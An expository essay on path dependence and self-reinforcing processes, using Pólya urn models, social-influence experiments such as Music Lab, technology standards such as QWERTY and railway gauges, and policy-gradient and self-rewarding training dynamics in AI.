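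Fixed steps can also prevent a process from settling. If a fair coin decides each colour regardless of the current share, steps of 10 percent keep the share fluctuating for ever, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Pemantle describes psychological models of learning that behave like this, in which a person repeatedly predicts whether a lamp will flash, and each result moves the probability of predicting a flash by a fixed fraction. An observer of such a process can forecast how often the share will be in a given range, but there is no final value to forecast.

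### Unequal merit

A difference in merit can remove all but one of the possible outcomes. Suppose that a fraction *t* of newcomers recognise that technology A is better and choose it whatever others have done, while the rest follow the majority of three earlier adopters. The urn function is then

*f*(*x*) = *t* + (1 − *t*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

A share of 100 percent is always a fixed point. The others are (1 ± √((1 − 9*t*)/(1 − *t*)))/4, which exist only when *t* is at most 1/9.

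| Newcomers who choose A on merit | Stable shares of A | Share that divides them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% or 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 6% or 100% | 44% |
| 10% | 17% or 100% | 33% |
| 12% | 100% | None |

If 10 percent of newcomers choose on merit, the better technology, A, can still get stuck at a sixth of the market. If 12 percent do, A is certain to take over from any starting point, but if it starts far behind, this can take too long to matter in practice. When A's share is near 25 percent, the chance that the next newcomer chooses A is only slightly higher than that share, so the share grows very slowly. On the deterministic path, the market must grow more than a hundred-million-fold for A's share to rise from 15 to 35 percent.

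Other processes with one possible outcome approach it quickly. Suppose a randomly chosen member recruits each new member of a club. The share of members who have recruited nobody converges to one half. *Quantitative limit theorems for generalized Pólya urns* (Neri and Pinto, 2026) proves an equivalent result about random trees, with an explicit bound. Once the club has *n* members, the chance that the share is ever again at least *d* away from one half is at most 108/(*d*²*n*). For a club of a million members and a distance of 5 percentage points, the bound is about 4 percent. Neri and Pinto did not try to make the constants as small as possible, so the true chance may be much lower.

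Merit can also affect how much each choice adds. If a red draw adds 11 balls and a black draw adds 10, red's share approaches 100 percent. According to a theorem in Pemantle's survey, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power 11/10. So once red is far ahead, the urn has to grow to about 2,000 times its size for the ratio of black balls to red to halve.

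Pemantle applies the same principle to a medical trial. The colour of the ball drawn decides which of two treatments the next patient receives, and the doctor adds a ball of that colour only if the treatment works. With probability 1, the better treatment's share approaches 100 percent. If the treatments work for 80 and 40 percent of patients, then in the long run the chance of assigning the worse one halves each time the number of patients quadruples. If they work for 60 and 50 percent, the number of patients must grow 64-fold for that chance to halve.

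Larger steps can remove this certainty. In a scheme that Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès studied, each success at step *n* moves the share a fraction *C*/(*n* + *C*) of the way towards the option that succeeded. The medical trial corresponds to *C* = 1. If the better option succeeds with probability *p*, the worse one has no chance of taking over when *C* is below 1/*p*, but some chance when *C* is larger. For *p* = 60 percent, the threshold is about 1.67. Above it, a run of early successes for the worse option can bring its share so close to 100 percent that the better one never recovers.

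### Options that arrive late

All these calculations assume a fixed list of options. In *The arrival of the new*, Marengo and Zeppini call such urns "closed world" models, because no new technology can challenge the existing ones. They start from an urn that Fred Hoppe introduced in 1984, which contains one special ball. Whenever that ball is drawn, it is returned along with a ball of a new colour. Any other draw follows Pólya's rule.

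New colours keep appearing in Hoppe's urn, but less and less often. The expected number of colours is about 9 after 7,000 draws and 16 after seven million. Colours that arrive late also have little influence. A colour that arrives with the thousandth coloured ball has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of ending with more than 1 percent of the urn. A forecast that ignores future arrivals therefore loses little accuracy.

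Outcomes can be harder to forecast if successful innovation encourages more innovation. In Marengo and Zeppini's urn model, each new colour receives a random fitness. If this is at least the average fitness of the existing colours, the urn gains another special ball, which introduces a new colour when drawn. In their simulations, bursts of new colours are followed by periods of competition among a stable set, after which newer successful colours displace the established ones. These results are simulated, not proved, but they show why a contest that looks settled may not be. An observer may also be unable to list the possible outcomes in advance.

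Whether a superior latecomer can displace an incumbent depends on the strength of the feedback. Under Pólya's rule, any lasting advantage in merit is eventually enough to do so. If a technology's attraction is its merit multiplied by its number of users to the power *g*, with *g* above 1, Gottfried and Grosskinsky compare technologies in large markets by merit × users^(*g* − 1). A newcomer with 1,000 users facing an incumbent with 100,000 must then be about 1.6 times as good when *g* is 1.1, 10 times as good when *g* is 1.5, and 100 times as good when *g* is 2. If attraction grows exponentially with users and both technologies already have many, the one with more users is almost certain to win, whatever fixed advantage in merit the other has.

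### Rare deviations

Choices in an urn model are permanent, but if people can revise theirs and occasionally make mistakes, past choices may stop affecting the outcome in the long run. According to *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players*, Foster and Young introduced *stochastic stability* in 1990 to describe how such populations behave in the long run. A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial part of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare.

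In a group of hunters who meet in pairs, each hunts either stags or rabbits. Two stag hunters who meet get 4 points each, but a stag hunter who meets a rabbit hunter gets nothing. Hunting rabbits always yields 3 points, so hunting stags is better only if more than 75 percent of the group does so. If the hunters never make mistakes, the group could hunt either stags or rabbits for ever, and an observer would need to know its history to say which.

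In one model from a class that Kandori, Mailath and Rob analysed in 1993, each person has a 90 percent chance in each period of choosing what would have done best against the group's current mix, and otherwise tosses a coin. This gives each person a 5 percent chance of making the wrong choice. A group of ten hunting stags will switch to rabbits if three or more people err in the same period, but a group hunting rabbits will switch to stags only if eight or more do.

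| Number of hunters | Average wait before the group abandons stags | Average wait before the group abandons rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87 periods | 620 million periods |
| 30 | 12,000 periods | 6 × 10²³ periods |
| 50 | 1.3 million periods | 4 × 10³⁸ periods |

In the long run, a group of ten favours stags in only about one period in seven million. The group will always switch again eventually, but an observer who knows nothing of its history can forecast its state at a distant date with near certainty. The predicted outcome is inefficient, since everyone would be better off hunting stags.

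Kandori and his co-authors proved that, as mistakes become rarer, a large enough group spends nearly all its time with the *risk-dominant* option, which in this game is the one that does better when half the group chooses each. Young proved a similar result the same year for players who respond to a sample of recent choices.

The long-run forecast can be useless over shorter horizons. Fifty people who now hunt stags have a 99.9 percent chance of continuing to do so throughout the next thousand periods, so over that horizon the group's current behavior is a better guide. Pemantle notes that the wait before a group abandons stags grows exponentially with the number of people. Rarer mistakes make the long-run forecast more certain, but it also takes longer to become useful. If the chance of a mistake falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, a group of ten takes about 8,800 periods to abandon stags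 instead of 87.

Escape is much faster if people respond only to their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose 50 stag hunters stand in a circle, and each considers only their own last choice and those of the two people beside them. Rabbits are the better choice if even one of these three hunted them last time. A single mistake therefore spreads in both directions and will usually convert the whole circle within about 25 periods, compared with an average wait of 1.3 million periods when everyone responds to the whole group. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) reports that regular local networks, such as grids, favour the risk-dominant option, but that on some other networks the wait can grow exponentially with the number of players.

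The forecast also depends on how people meet and learn. When players face random opponents instead of the population's average behaviour, the stochastically stable state can depend on the number of players. Skyrms and Pemantle simulated the same hunting game with people who also learned whom to hunt with. Everyone eventually made the same choice, but which one was random. They usually ended up hunting stags when people had a 1 in 100 chance of revising their choice after each round, but ended up hunting rabbits in 78 percent of runs when the chance was 1 in 10.

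### Deterministic processes

A process can be hard to forecast even without any randomness. Newton's method for solving the equation *x*³ = *x* starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces *x* by

2*x*³/(3*x*² − 1).

The equation has three solutions, −1, 0 and 1, and almost every guess leads to one of them. A guess of 0.44 leads to 0, a guess of 0.45 leads to −1, and a guess of 0.46 leads to 1. Starting from 0.45, the values are roughly −0.464, 0.567 and −10.1 before they approach −1. Repeating the calculation from exactly 0.45 always gives the same result, but someone who knows only that the guess lies between 0.44 and 0.46 cannot predict which solution it will lead to.

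Greater precision helps only up to a point. Just above 0.4472, the guesses fall into intervals that lead alternately to −1 and 1, and these intervals get narrower closer to 0.4472. Each step here multiplies a small difference between two guesses by about six, so a difference in the twelfth decimal place can change the final answer after about 15 steps.

Computer simulations of Pólya's urn are deterministic. The program generates its "random" draws by a fixed calculation from a starting number, called a seed. The same seed always produces the same final share, but the next seed usually produces a quite different one. For someone who does not know the seed, the final share is as uncertain as in a real urn. Someone who knows the seed and the program can find the final share, but generally only by carrying out the draws.

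An observer can forecast a deterministic process by running an exact copy of it first. This takes as much computation as the process itself unless someone finds a shortcut, and the copy must match in every detail that affects the result, including how the computer rounds numbers. An observer who knows the input only approximately can run many slightly different copies and count how often each outcome occurs. For guesses spread evenly between 0.44 and 0.46, this would give the probabilities of −1, 0 and 1, but not the outcome for any one guess.

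## Tests with people and markets

Researchers can simulate a thousand urns and compare where they end up, but a real market runs only once. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) illustrates the problem with the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected before it sold millions of copies. The book may have caught on by luck, or it may have been exactly what readers wanted and the publishers misjudged it. Even detailed sales records cannot show which explanation is right, because they fit both.

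To find out whether chance helped a book succeed, someone would have to rerun history several times from the day of publication. If the book succeeded every time, its qualities would explain its success, but if it sometimes flopped, chance must have played a part.

Experimenters can do something similar on a small scale by randomly dividing people into populations that start from the same position and cannot see one another. These populations will differ slightly even if everyone decides alone, just as two runs of 700 coin tosses rarely give the same number of heads. Experimenters therefore also need to measure how much populations differ when nobody can see anyone else's choices.

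A few parallel histories can show that more than one outcome is possible, but they may not include every possible outcome. An outcome with a 10 percent probability has a 43 percent chance of not appearing in any of eight histories.

### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two experiments on a music website, Music Lab, with 14,341 participants in all. Visitors, most of them young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by obscure bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight parallel "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

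The songs had to be unknown, because an existing reputation would have given a song the same head start in every world. The researchers excluded bands that had toured widely, and two pop music experts recognised none of the remaining songs or bands. Participants' own answers were less informative, because about 15 percent said they had at least heard of a fictitious band, Peter on Fire.

In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity matter much more. According to Salganik and Watts, the chance that a visitor to one of these worlds would listen to the most popular song was about 20 percent in the first experiment and almost 50 percent in the second. For a song of middling popularity, the chance was about 5 to 7 percent in both.

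The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. At 0.5, the shares of two songs picked at random differ on average by about 2 percentage points, which is equal to the average song's share.

| Experiment | Gini coefficient without download counts | Gini coefficient in the eight worlds with counts |
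|---|---|---|
| 1 (random order) | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| 2 (sorted by popularity) | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

To measure unpredictability, they averaged the difference in a song's share of downloads over all 28 pairs of worlds, then averaged the result over all songs. With only three worlds, a song with 6 percent of downloads in one and 3 percent in each of the others would score 2 percentage points. For comparison, they repeatedly split the people who saw no counts into two random halves and measured the difference in share between the halves.

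In both experiments, the eight worlds differed from one another by more than the random halves did, and chance is very unlikely to explain this. The measured difference between worlds was about 50 percent larger in the second experiment, but this increase is less certain, because chance alone would produce one as large about 6 percent of the time.

A forecasting exercise by Salganik and Watts shows the size of the effect more clearly. Suppose someone tries to predict every song's share of downloads in one world of the second experiment. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives all songs equal shares will assign about 38 percent of downloads to the wrong songs. One who knows how popular each song was among people who saw no download counts will still get about 32 percent wrong. Some of this error is sampling noise. Each world had only about a thousand downloads across 48 songs, so even without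 social influence the second forecaster would probably misplace around 10 percent.

### How far quality limited the outcome

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Between worlds, the best songs varied most in market share, and the songs in the middle varied most in rank.

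Averages over the eight worlds were much easier to predict. A song's average rank in the first experiment had a correlation of 0.93 with its average rank in the second. As with a collection of urns, a forecaster could have predicted the average result across many worlds well, but not the result in a single world.

Salganik and colleagues call this unpredictability "inherent" because knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. In Arthur's terms, that is true for an observer who knows the population's tastes but not the order in which people will arrive. Someone who knew each visitor's taste and position in that order could presumably have forecast better.

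Not every early accident had a lasting effect. In one world, the seventh visitor downloaded almost every song, which made the songs' download shares nearly equal. Inequality then rose again, and that world ended with a Gini coefficient of 0.33, well within the range of the other worlds.

Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Inequality was about the same, but the outcomes seemed somewhat more predictable. They suspect this is because the new participants listened to about twice as many songs each, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. The results for particular songs also changed. For example, "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

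### Which party takes which side

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the same method to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, to test whether American parties take sides on new issues because of deep differences in values or could easily have taken each other's sides. They divided 2,271 Democrats and Republicans among ten worlds and asked them whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar topics, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of these worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats had so far been more likely to agree with it, and in red if Republicans had. In the other two, participants saw no such information.

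Without the information, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. With it, the average gap between the parties' rates of agreement was 29 percentage points among people who identified strongly with a party and 21 points among the rest, more than twice the gap without it.

The parties swapped sides between worlds on 13 of the 20 issues. Macy and colleagues compared pairs of worlds and found that the party more likely to agree with a statement differed 49 percent of the time, about as often as two coin tosses differ. The count of 13 presumably includes only clear reversals, since reversals on only 13 issues could produce a difference in at most 37 percent of comparisons.

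The gap between the parties among the first ten people to respond in a world was a good predictor of the gap among everyone who came later, with a correlation of 0.67. The gap among people who saw no information was a worse predictor. The paper gives its correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another, both well below 0.67.

Which opinions went together was also largely arbitrary. The correlations between pairs of opinions in one world explained only 3 percent of the variation in the same correlations in another.

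A simple urn-like model shows why the sides could reverse. About 62 percent of responses matched the respondent's party. Suppose that when Democrats are ahead on a statement, 62 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans agree with it, and the figures swap when Republicans are ahead. Participants could see which party was ahead but not by how much, so a tiny lead has the same effect as a large one. The gap so moves towards 24 points in favour of whichever party leads early.

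Suppose a statement also has enough intrinsic appeal to Democrats to put them 10 points ahead without any social influence. If appeal and influence simply add up, the gap can settle at 34 points in favour of Democrats or 14 in favour of Republicans. A Republican lead becomes impossible only if the intrinsic appeal is worth more than 24 points. Macy and colleagues similarly conclude from their data that which side each party takes becomes unpredictable when social influence is stronger than intrinsic appeal.

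Their second experiment, with 2,310 people, supports this. Before giving an opinion, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would agree more, with a chance to win $100. These tasks apparently drew attention away from what earlier participants had said, and 38 percent of predictions went against it. The outcome then correlated more strongly with the views of people who saw no information (0.69) than with the first ten responses (0.42).

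### When early luck fades

Music Lab's worlds differed when the experiments ended, but they might not have stayed different. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested this by inverting the ranking once it had formed. The most popular song appeared at the bottom with the lowest download count, the least popular at the top with the highest, and so on for the songs in between. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

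Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed these data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and found that the false popularity was also fading. The inversion had swapped 24 pairs of songs, putting the worse song ahead in 20 of them. In all 20, the worse song's advantage shrank as the experiment went on. In the second half of the period after the inversion, the song that had been moved from first place to last got more downloads than the song that had replaced it at the top, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

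The original Music Lab data show a similar trend. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the ranking by quality. The benchmark in the table is the correlation for samples of the same size from people who saw no download counts.

| Experiment | Average correlation, earlier half | Average correlation, later half | Benchmark, later half |
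|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

By the end of the first experiment, people who saw download counts ranked the songs almost the same way as people who didn't. The two groups' rankings were less alike at the end of the second experiment, but the same song was the most popular in seven of its eight worlds.

Salganik and colleagues argued that longer experiments would probably have given similar results, because their measures of inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. But these measures average over all songs, so they can stay level while individual songs change places. Van de Rijt disagrees with Salganik and colleagues about whether a worse song can stay ahead of a better one, but does not dispute that the songs' shares varied between worlds.

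Van de Rijt collected experiments in which researchers had made one option look popular, and plotted the percentage of people who chose that option against its share of earlier choices. This plot is an urn function. An option can keep its lead only if the curve reaches the diagonal, meaning that the percentage of newcomers who choose it is at least as large as its present share.

| Option made to look popular | Share of earlier choices | Share of next choices |
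|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about the length of a line | 100% | 37% |
| The same, after one person gives the right answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Wrong guess about which urn a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same, with a smaller majority | 64% | 57% |
| Crowdfunding project with four donations instead of one | 80% | 66% |
| Wine with vinegar in it | 88% | 17% |

All of these points lie below the diagonal. In each case people followed the crowd, but too weakly to keep it at its present size.

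A curve measured at only a few points might still reach the diagonal somewhere between them, so Van de Rijt ran a new experiment that was long enough to converge. Participants chose between two options in each of seven areas, including wallpaper, music and fictional election candidates. Among those who saw no information about popularity, between 31 and 41 percent chose the less popular option. Other participants saw false initial counts that gave this option about 93 percent of the choices. Around half of the first hundred people chose it, but later people chose it less and less, and in all seven cases the other option ended up ahead. Over the whole experiment, the percentage choosing the less popular option was within 5 points of the percentage among people who saw no counts.

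Lock-in did occur when popularity limited what people could choose. In another version of the experiment, the computer picked two earlier participants at random and offered the newcomer only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen A, the newcomer got A automatically. Let *x* be A's share and *q* the fraction of people with a real choice who pick A. Then

*f*(*x*) = *x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*q*, so *f*(*x*) − *x* = (2*q* − 1)*x*(1 − *x*).

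If *q* is exactly one half, this is Pólya's urn. If *q* stays above one half, A's share goes to 100 percent, and if it stays below, to 0. For two of the seven questions, the worse option locked in because about 54 and 55 percent of the people with a choice picked it, compared with 40 and 31 percent of those who saw no counts. Its false popularity had to sway only a slight majority.

Van de Rijt concludes that people's readiness to copy others is rarely enough for lock-in, which usually also requires something that restricts their choices or changes the value of the options. For example, media coverage can restrict choices by ignoring unpopular options, and a technology can become more valuable as more people use it, which is the case Arthur modelled.

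### QWERTY

Researchers cannot rerun the history of a real market, so they have to reconstruct how a technology became the standard and judge whether it could have lost. The most disputed case is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David made famous in 1985 as an example of a standard determined by historical events. Puffert, an economic historian who has defended the importance of path dependence, reviews the dispute.

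QWERTY was designed partly to prevent jams in an early typewriter that soon went out of use. In David's account, it won because schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists were available, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. Later keyboards could not replace QWERTY because of this cycle. David cited experiments in which the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s performed much better.

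Liebowitz and Margolis replied in 1990 that those experiments were dubious. They argued that better experiments showed retraining typists would never recover its cost, and that ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert accepts that switching would cost more than it gained, but he cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives.

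A small difference in efficiency between QWERTY and Dvorak makes the case less alarming, but if anything it makes QWERTY's victory harder to predict, because chance can more easily determine which of two almost equally good keyboards wins. Dvorak also did not exist when QWERTY won, so we can learn little about the original contest by comparing the two.

Two of their other arguments concern that contest. Some popular accounts credit QWERTY's success to a single typing competition, and Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on other keyboards won competitions too. This weakens the claim that one event was decisive, but Puffert points out that David's explanation relied mainly on typing lessons. Liebowitz and Margolis also inferred from the vigorous competition among manufacturers that QWERTY must have spread because it was the most effective design. If so, an observer who had tested the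 early keyboards could have predicted the winner. Puffert finds their inference plausible but notes that they had no direct evidence for it. Manufacturers may equally have adopted QWERTY because so many typists already knew it.

Evidence about who taught the first touch-typists could help decide between these explanations. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that manufacturers could have trained typists on any keyboard they sold, which would have cancelled QWERTY's advantage. They did not show that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

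### Railway gauges

More than half of the world's railway lines have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The engineer George Stephenson knew this gauge from horse-drawn coal carts at mines near Newcastle and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert, who has studied the history of gauges, argues that if those rivals had won, or if Stephenson had worked at almost any other mine, the world's railways would have developed differently.

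Engineers have usually thought a somewhat broader gauge would be better. But new railways gained a great deal from exchanging trains with their neighbours, so they nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined. As a result, the gauge stayed in use after all the original equipment was gone.

Railway gauges come closer than keyboards to providing several independent histories to compare, because many regions built their first railways separately. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in widespread use, and Australia and Argentina still have three each. Puffert denies that differences in technology or traffic explain why regions use different gauges today. In each region, much depended on which engineer happened to choose the first gauge.

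Engineers moved between countries and followed the same fashions, so these histories, unlike Music Lab's worlds, were not independent. Broad gauges were popular from the late 1830s, when builders wanted room for more powerful locomotives. Narrow gauges became popular in the 1860s because they allowed sharper curves through mountains. Someone who knew when a region would build its first line could therefore have predicted its gauge better than chance.

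Some of these differences did not last. North America moved to a single standard fairly quickly once long-distance traffic made it worthwhile. Spain has kept its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. Wherever a region did standardise, it chose one of the earliest gauges. Early history thus limited the possible outcomes even where a region later changed its gauge.

### How much of the critique concerns unpredictability

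Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. The first is harmless, the second is inefficiency that people could not have foreseen or could not afford to correct, and the third is inefficiency they could have remedied. Liebowitz and Margolis say that nobody has demonstrated a real third-degree case.

Stephenson's gauge appears to be a second-degree case, since its builders could not have foreseen modern railways and converting now would cost more than it saved. Puffert suggests Britain's small coal wagons as a possible third-degree case. By one estimate, replacing them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent, but they stayed in use until the government nationalised the railways and collieries after the Second World War. The railways would have had to pay for the change, while regulations protected the collieries that owned many of the wagons. Although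 the case illustrates inefficiency well, it is a poor example of unpredictability, because anyone who knew the regulations could have expected the wagons to last.

The degrees measure only how wasteful an outcome is. If every alleged third-degree case turned out to be first-degree, economists would have less reason to worry about market failure but would be no better at predicting winners.

Liebowitz and Margolis link efficiency to predictability when they describe the standard economic model as one of "relentlessly rational behavior leading to efficient, and therefore predictable, outcomes". This inference holds only if one option is clearly best and people can tell which it is before they choose. Puffert stresses that poor foresight is normal when a technology is new.

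Liebowitz and Margolis challenge unpredictability most directly when they offer another reason for a product's success. Arthur had suggested that the VHS video recorder beat Betamax because rental shops stocked more films for the system with more users. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that VHS won because its tapes played for longer, while early Betamax tapes could not hold a whole American football game. If that was decisive, someone who understood what buyers wanted could have predicted the result. Puffert cites research by Michael Cusumano and others which found that the rental market developed only after VHS was well ahead. The same research found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. Longer tapes may therefore have given VHS a lead that then reinforced itself.

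### The evidence for each claim

The experiments give good evidence that social influence can make outcomes unpredictable for as long as an experiment lasts. Random assignment made the populations alike at the start, yet songs' shares and parties' positions differed more between populations than chance alone would explain. The evidence that these differences would last is weaker. The songs in Salganik's experiments were moving towards the ranking by quality when the experiments stopped. Political opinions in Macy's study showed no sign of converging, but each population had only about 230 participants.

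The evidence that such processes settle comes mainly from other sources. Participants' choices in van de Rijt's experiment did settle, but close to what people would have chosen without any influence, and a small survey could have predicted that result. In the version where popularity restricted people's choices, the worse option sometimes locked in, but only after the experimenter had given it an enormous lead. Railway gauges have lasted far longer than any experiment, but nobody can repeat the history from the 1820s onward to see how often Stephenson's gauge would win.

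None of these studies therefore shows both properties of Pólya's urn, that shares settle permanently and that nobody could have predicted where. To test for both, researchers would need many populations that start with no option ahead and continue until the shares stop changing. Each Music Lab experiment needed about 7,000 people to produce eight histories and a comparison group, so histories ten times as long would need about 70,000.

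## Self-reinforcement in AI training

In reinforcement learning, an AI model samples an action, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question, and receives a reward. If the reward is good, training makes that action more likely, and the next sample comes from the updated model. This process has the structure of an urn, so an action that the model happens to try early gets more chances to earn a reward and become even more likely.

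Training on a fixed dataset lacks this loop. A language model that learns to predict the next word in a collection of web pages sees the same pages regardless of what it has learned. Chance still enters through the random starting parameters, and its effect can last. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from random parameters of different sizes. With a simple optimiser and small steps, every network fitted its training images almost perfectly, but accuracy on new images ranged from 59 to 85 percent depending on the size of the starting parameters. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left that range almost unchanged, but tuning the same optimiser well removed it. A model's past can therefore affect the result even when the model doesn't choose its own examples, but how long that effect lasts depends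 on the training method.

Some systems that collect their own data can be modelled exactly as urns. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) uses a generalised Pólya urn to model software that decides where to send police and then learns from the crimes they record there. Franchini describes a recommender system with one user and two items that follows the feedback rule of Drinea and colleagues, so strong enough feedback eventually confines the user's clicks to one item. Urn models fit neural networks less closely, because one update changes the probabilities of many actions at once.

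### Settling on the worse action

The simplest test case is a *bandit*, a repeated choice between a few actions that each give a reward. A *policy* gives the model's probability of picking each action. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy a little after each choice, in a direction that should raise the expected reward.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proved that one of these methods, the natural policy gradient, can settle permanently on the wrong action. In its example, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The model keeps a score θ and picks the better action with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)). The update compares each reward with a reference level called the *baseline*. If the baseline is −1, even a reward of 0 is above it, so choosing either action makes that action more likely to be chosen again. With step size α, the score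 rises by 2α/*p* after the better action and falls by α/(1 − *p*) after the worse one.

On average this favours the better action, since the expected change in the score is

*p* × 2α/*p* − (1 − *p*) × α/(1 − *p*) = α,

which is always positive. But suppose that α is 1, a large step, and that the two actions start level. If the model picks the worse action, the probability of picking it again rises from 50 to 88 percent. After a second pick it is 96 percent, and after a third 98.5 percent. The chance of picking the worse action every time is

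0.5 × 0.88 × 0.96 × 0.985 × … ≈ 0.41.

The average stays favourable only because the rare tries of the better action produce enormous upward steps, which doesn't help in a run where the model never tries it. Chung and colleagues simulated 100 runs at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs got stuck on the worse action.

Chung and colleagues trace the problem to *on-policy* sampling, in which the model learns only from actions its current policy chooses. A bad update makes the policy worse, which makes the next samples worse. They prove that the policy converges to the best action if training samples every action often enough. In the two-action example, a baseline between 0 and 1 also solves the problem, because the better action then counts as a success and the worse one as a failure.

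### How fast an update commits

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for this kind of failure. If the model picks the same action every time, and the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*^κ after *t* picks, then κ is the training method's *committal rate* for that action. Mei and colleagues proved that if κ is above 1 for any inferior action, the model is not certain to settle on the best one.

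The feedback urns have the same threshold. Their committal rate κ is *g*, since the chance of drawing black shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*^*g* if every draw is red. The natural policy gradient commits exponentially fast, so its κ is infinite. The standard policy gradient has a κ of exactly 1, like Pólya's urn. Pólya's urn has a random limit because neither colour is better than the other, whereas in a bandit the rewards pull the policy towards the best action.

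A low committal rate is necessary for certain success but doesn't guarantee it, since a method that never changes the policy has a rate of zero. Mei and colleagues also proved a trade-off for a broad class of methods that have no outside information about which action is best. Such a method can be certain to reach the best action, but only if its shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than 1/*t*.

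Mei and colleagues suggest that practitioners repeat a training run with different random seeds and keep the best result because any single run can get stuck. If 22 percent of runs get stuck, the chance that five independent runs all do so is about 1 in 2,000. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem covers simpler methods than those in common use. Proximal policy optimisation, a popular method related to the natural policy gradient, limits how far each update can go, and they did not settle how such limits affect the outcome.

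Later proofs have narrowed the scope of these results. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that the standard policy gradient almost surely reaches the best action even with a constant step size. No action's probability can fall faster than in proportion to 1/*t*, so the model tries every action infinitely often. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to constant steps of any size, and *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extended it to some models in which different actions share parameters. So when one action is clearly best, permanent lock-in on another results from particular update rules, and reinforcement learning can avoid it. Learning may still be slow, because the standard method can spend a great many steps on a plateau before it improves.

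Suppose that two equally good actions, A and B, each earn a reward of 1, that the baseline is zero, and that the model picks A with probability *p*. Under the standard policy gradient with learning rate α, A's score relative to B's rises by 2α(1 − *p*) when the model picks A and falls by 2α*p* when it picks B. The average change is zero, so the relative score is a martingale. It cannot settle at a finite value, because the steps near any such value don't shrink to zero. A martingale that doesn't settle, and whose steps have a fixed maximum size, must swing without limit in both directions. The model therefore keeps alternating forever between being almost certain to pick A and almost certain to pick B.

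With the same rewards, the natural policy gradient can lock in on either action. If the baseline is 1 instead of zero, neither method changes the policy. So when the reward doesn't distinguish between two behaviours, a technical detail of the update can determine whether a model settles on one of them.

### Models that reward themselves

In a bandit the reward comes from outside, but some training methods derive it from the model's own answers. A language model answers each problem several times, and the training program rewards the answers that agree with the majority, so nobody needs to know the right answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why this often improves reasoning at first and later ruins it. As training continues, the model's answers to each problem agree more and more while its accuracy falls. In extreme cases it gives the same answer to every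 problem.

Ding cites experiments by He and colleagues (2026) on language models, in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. This is puzzling because more data usually makes training safer.

Take one problem with two possible answers, and suppose the model gives answer A with probability *p* and makes three tries. Ding shows that the average update to the score for A is proportional to

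*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

This equals the urn function's height above the diagonal when newcomers always follow the majority of three, so the answer that is ahead tends to win. A forecaster who has measured the model's initial preference on a problem can therefore usually predict its final answer, unless the two answers start out almost equally likely.

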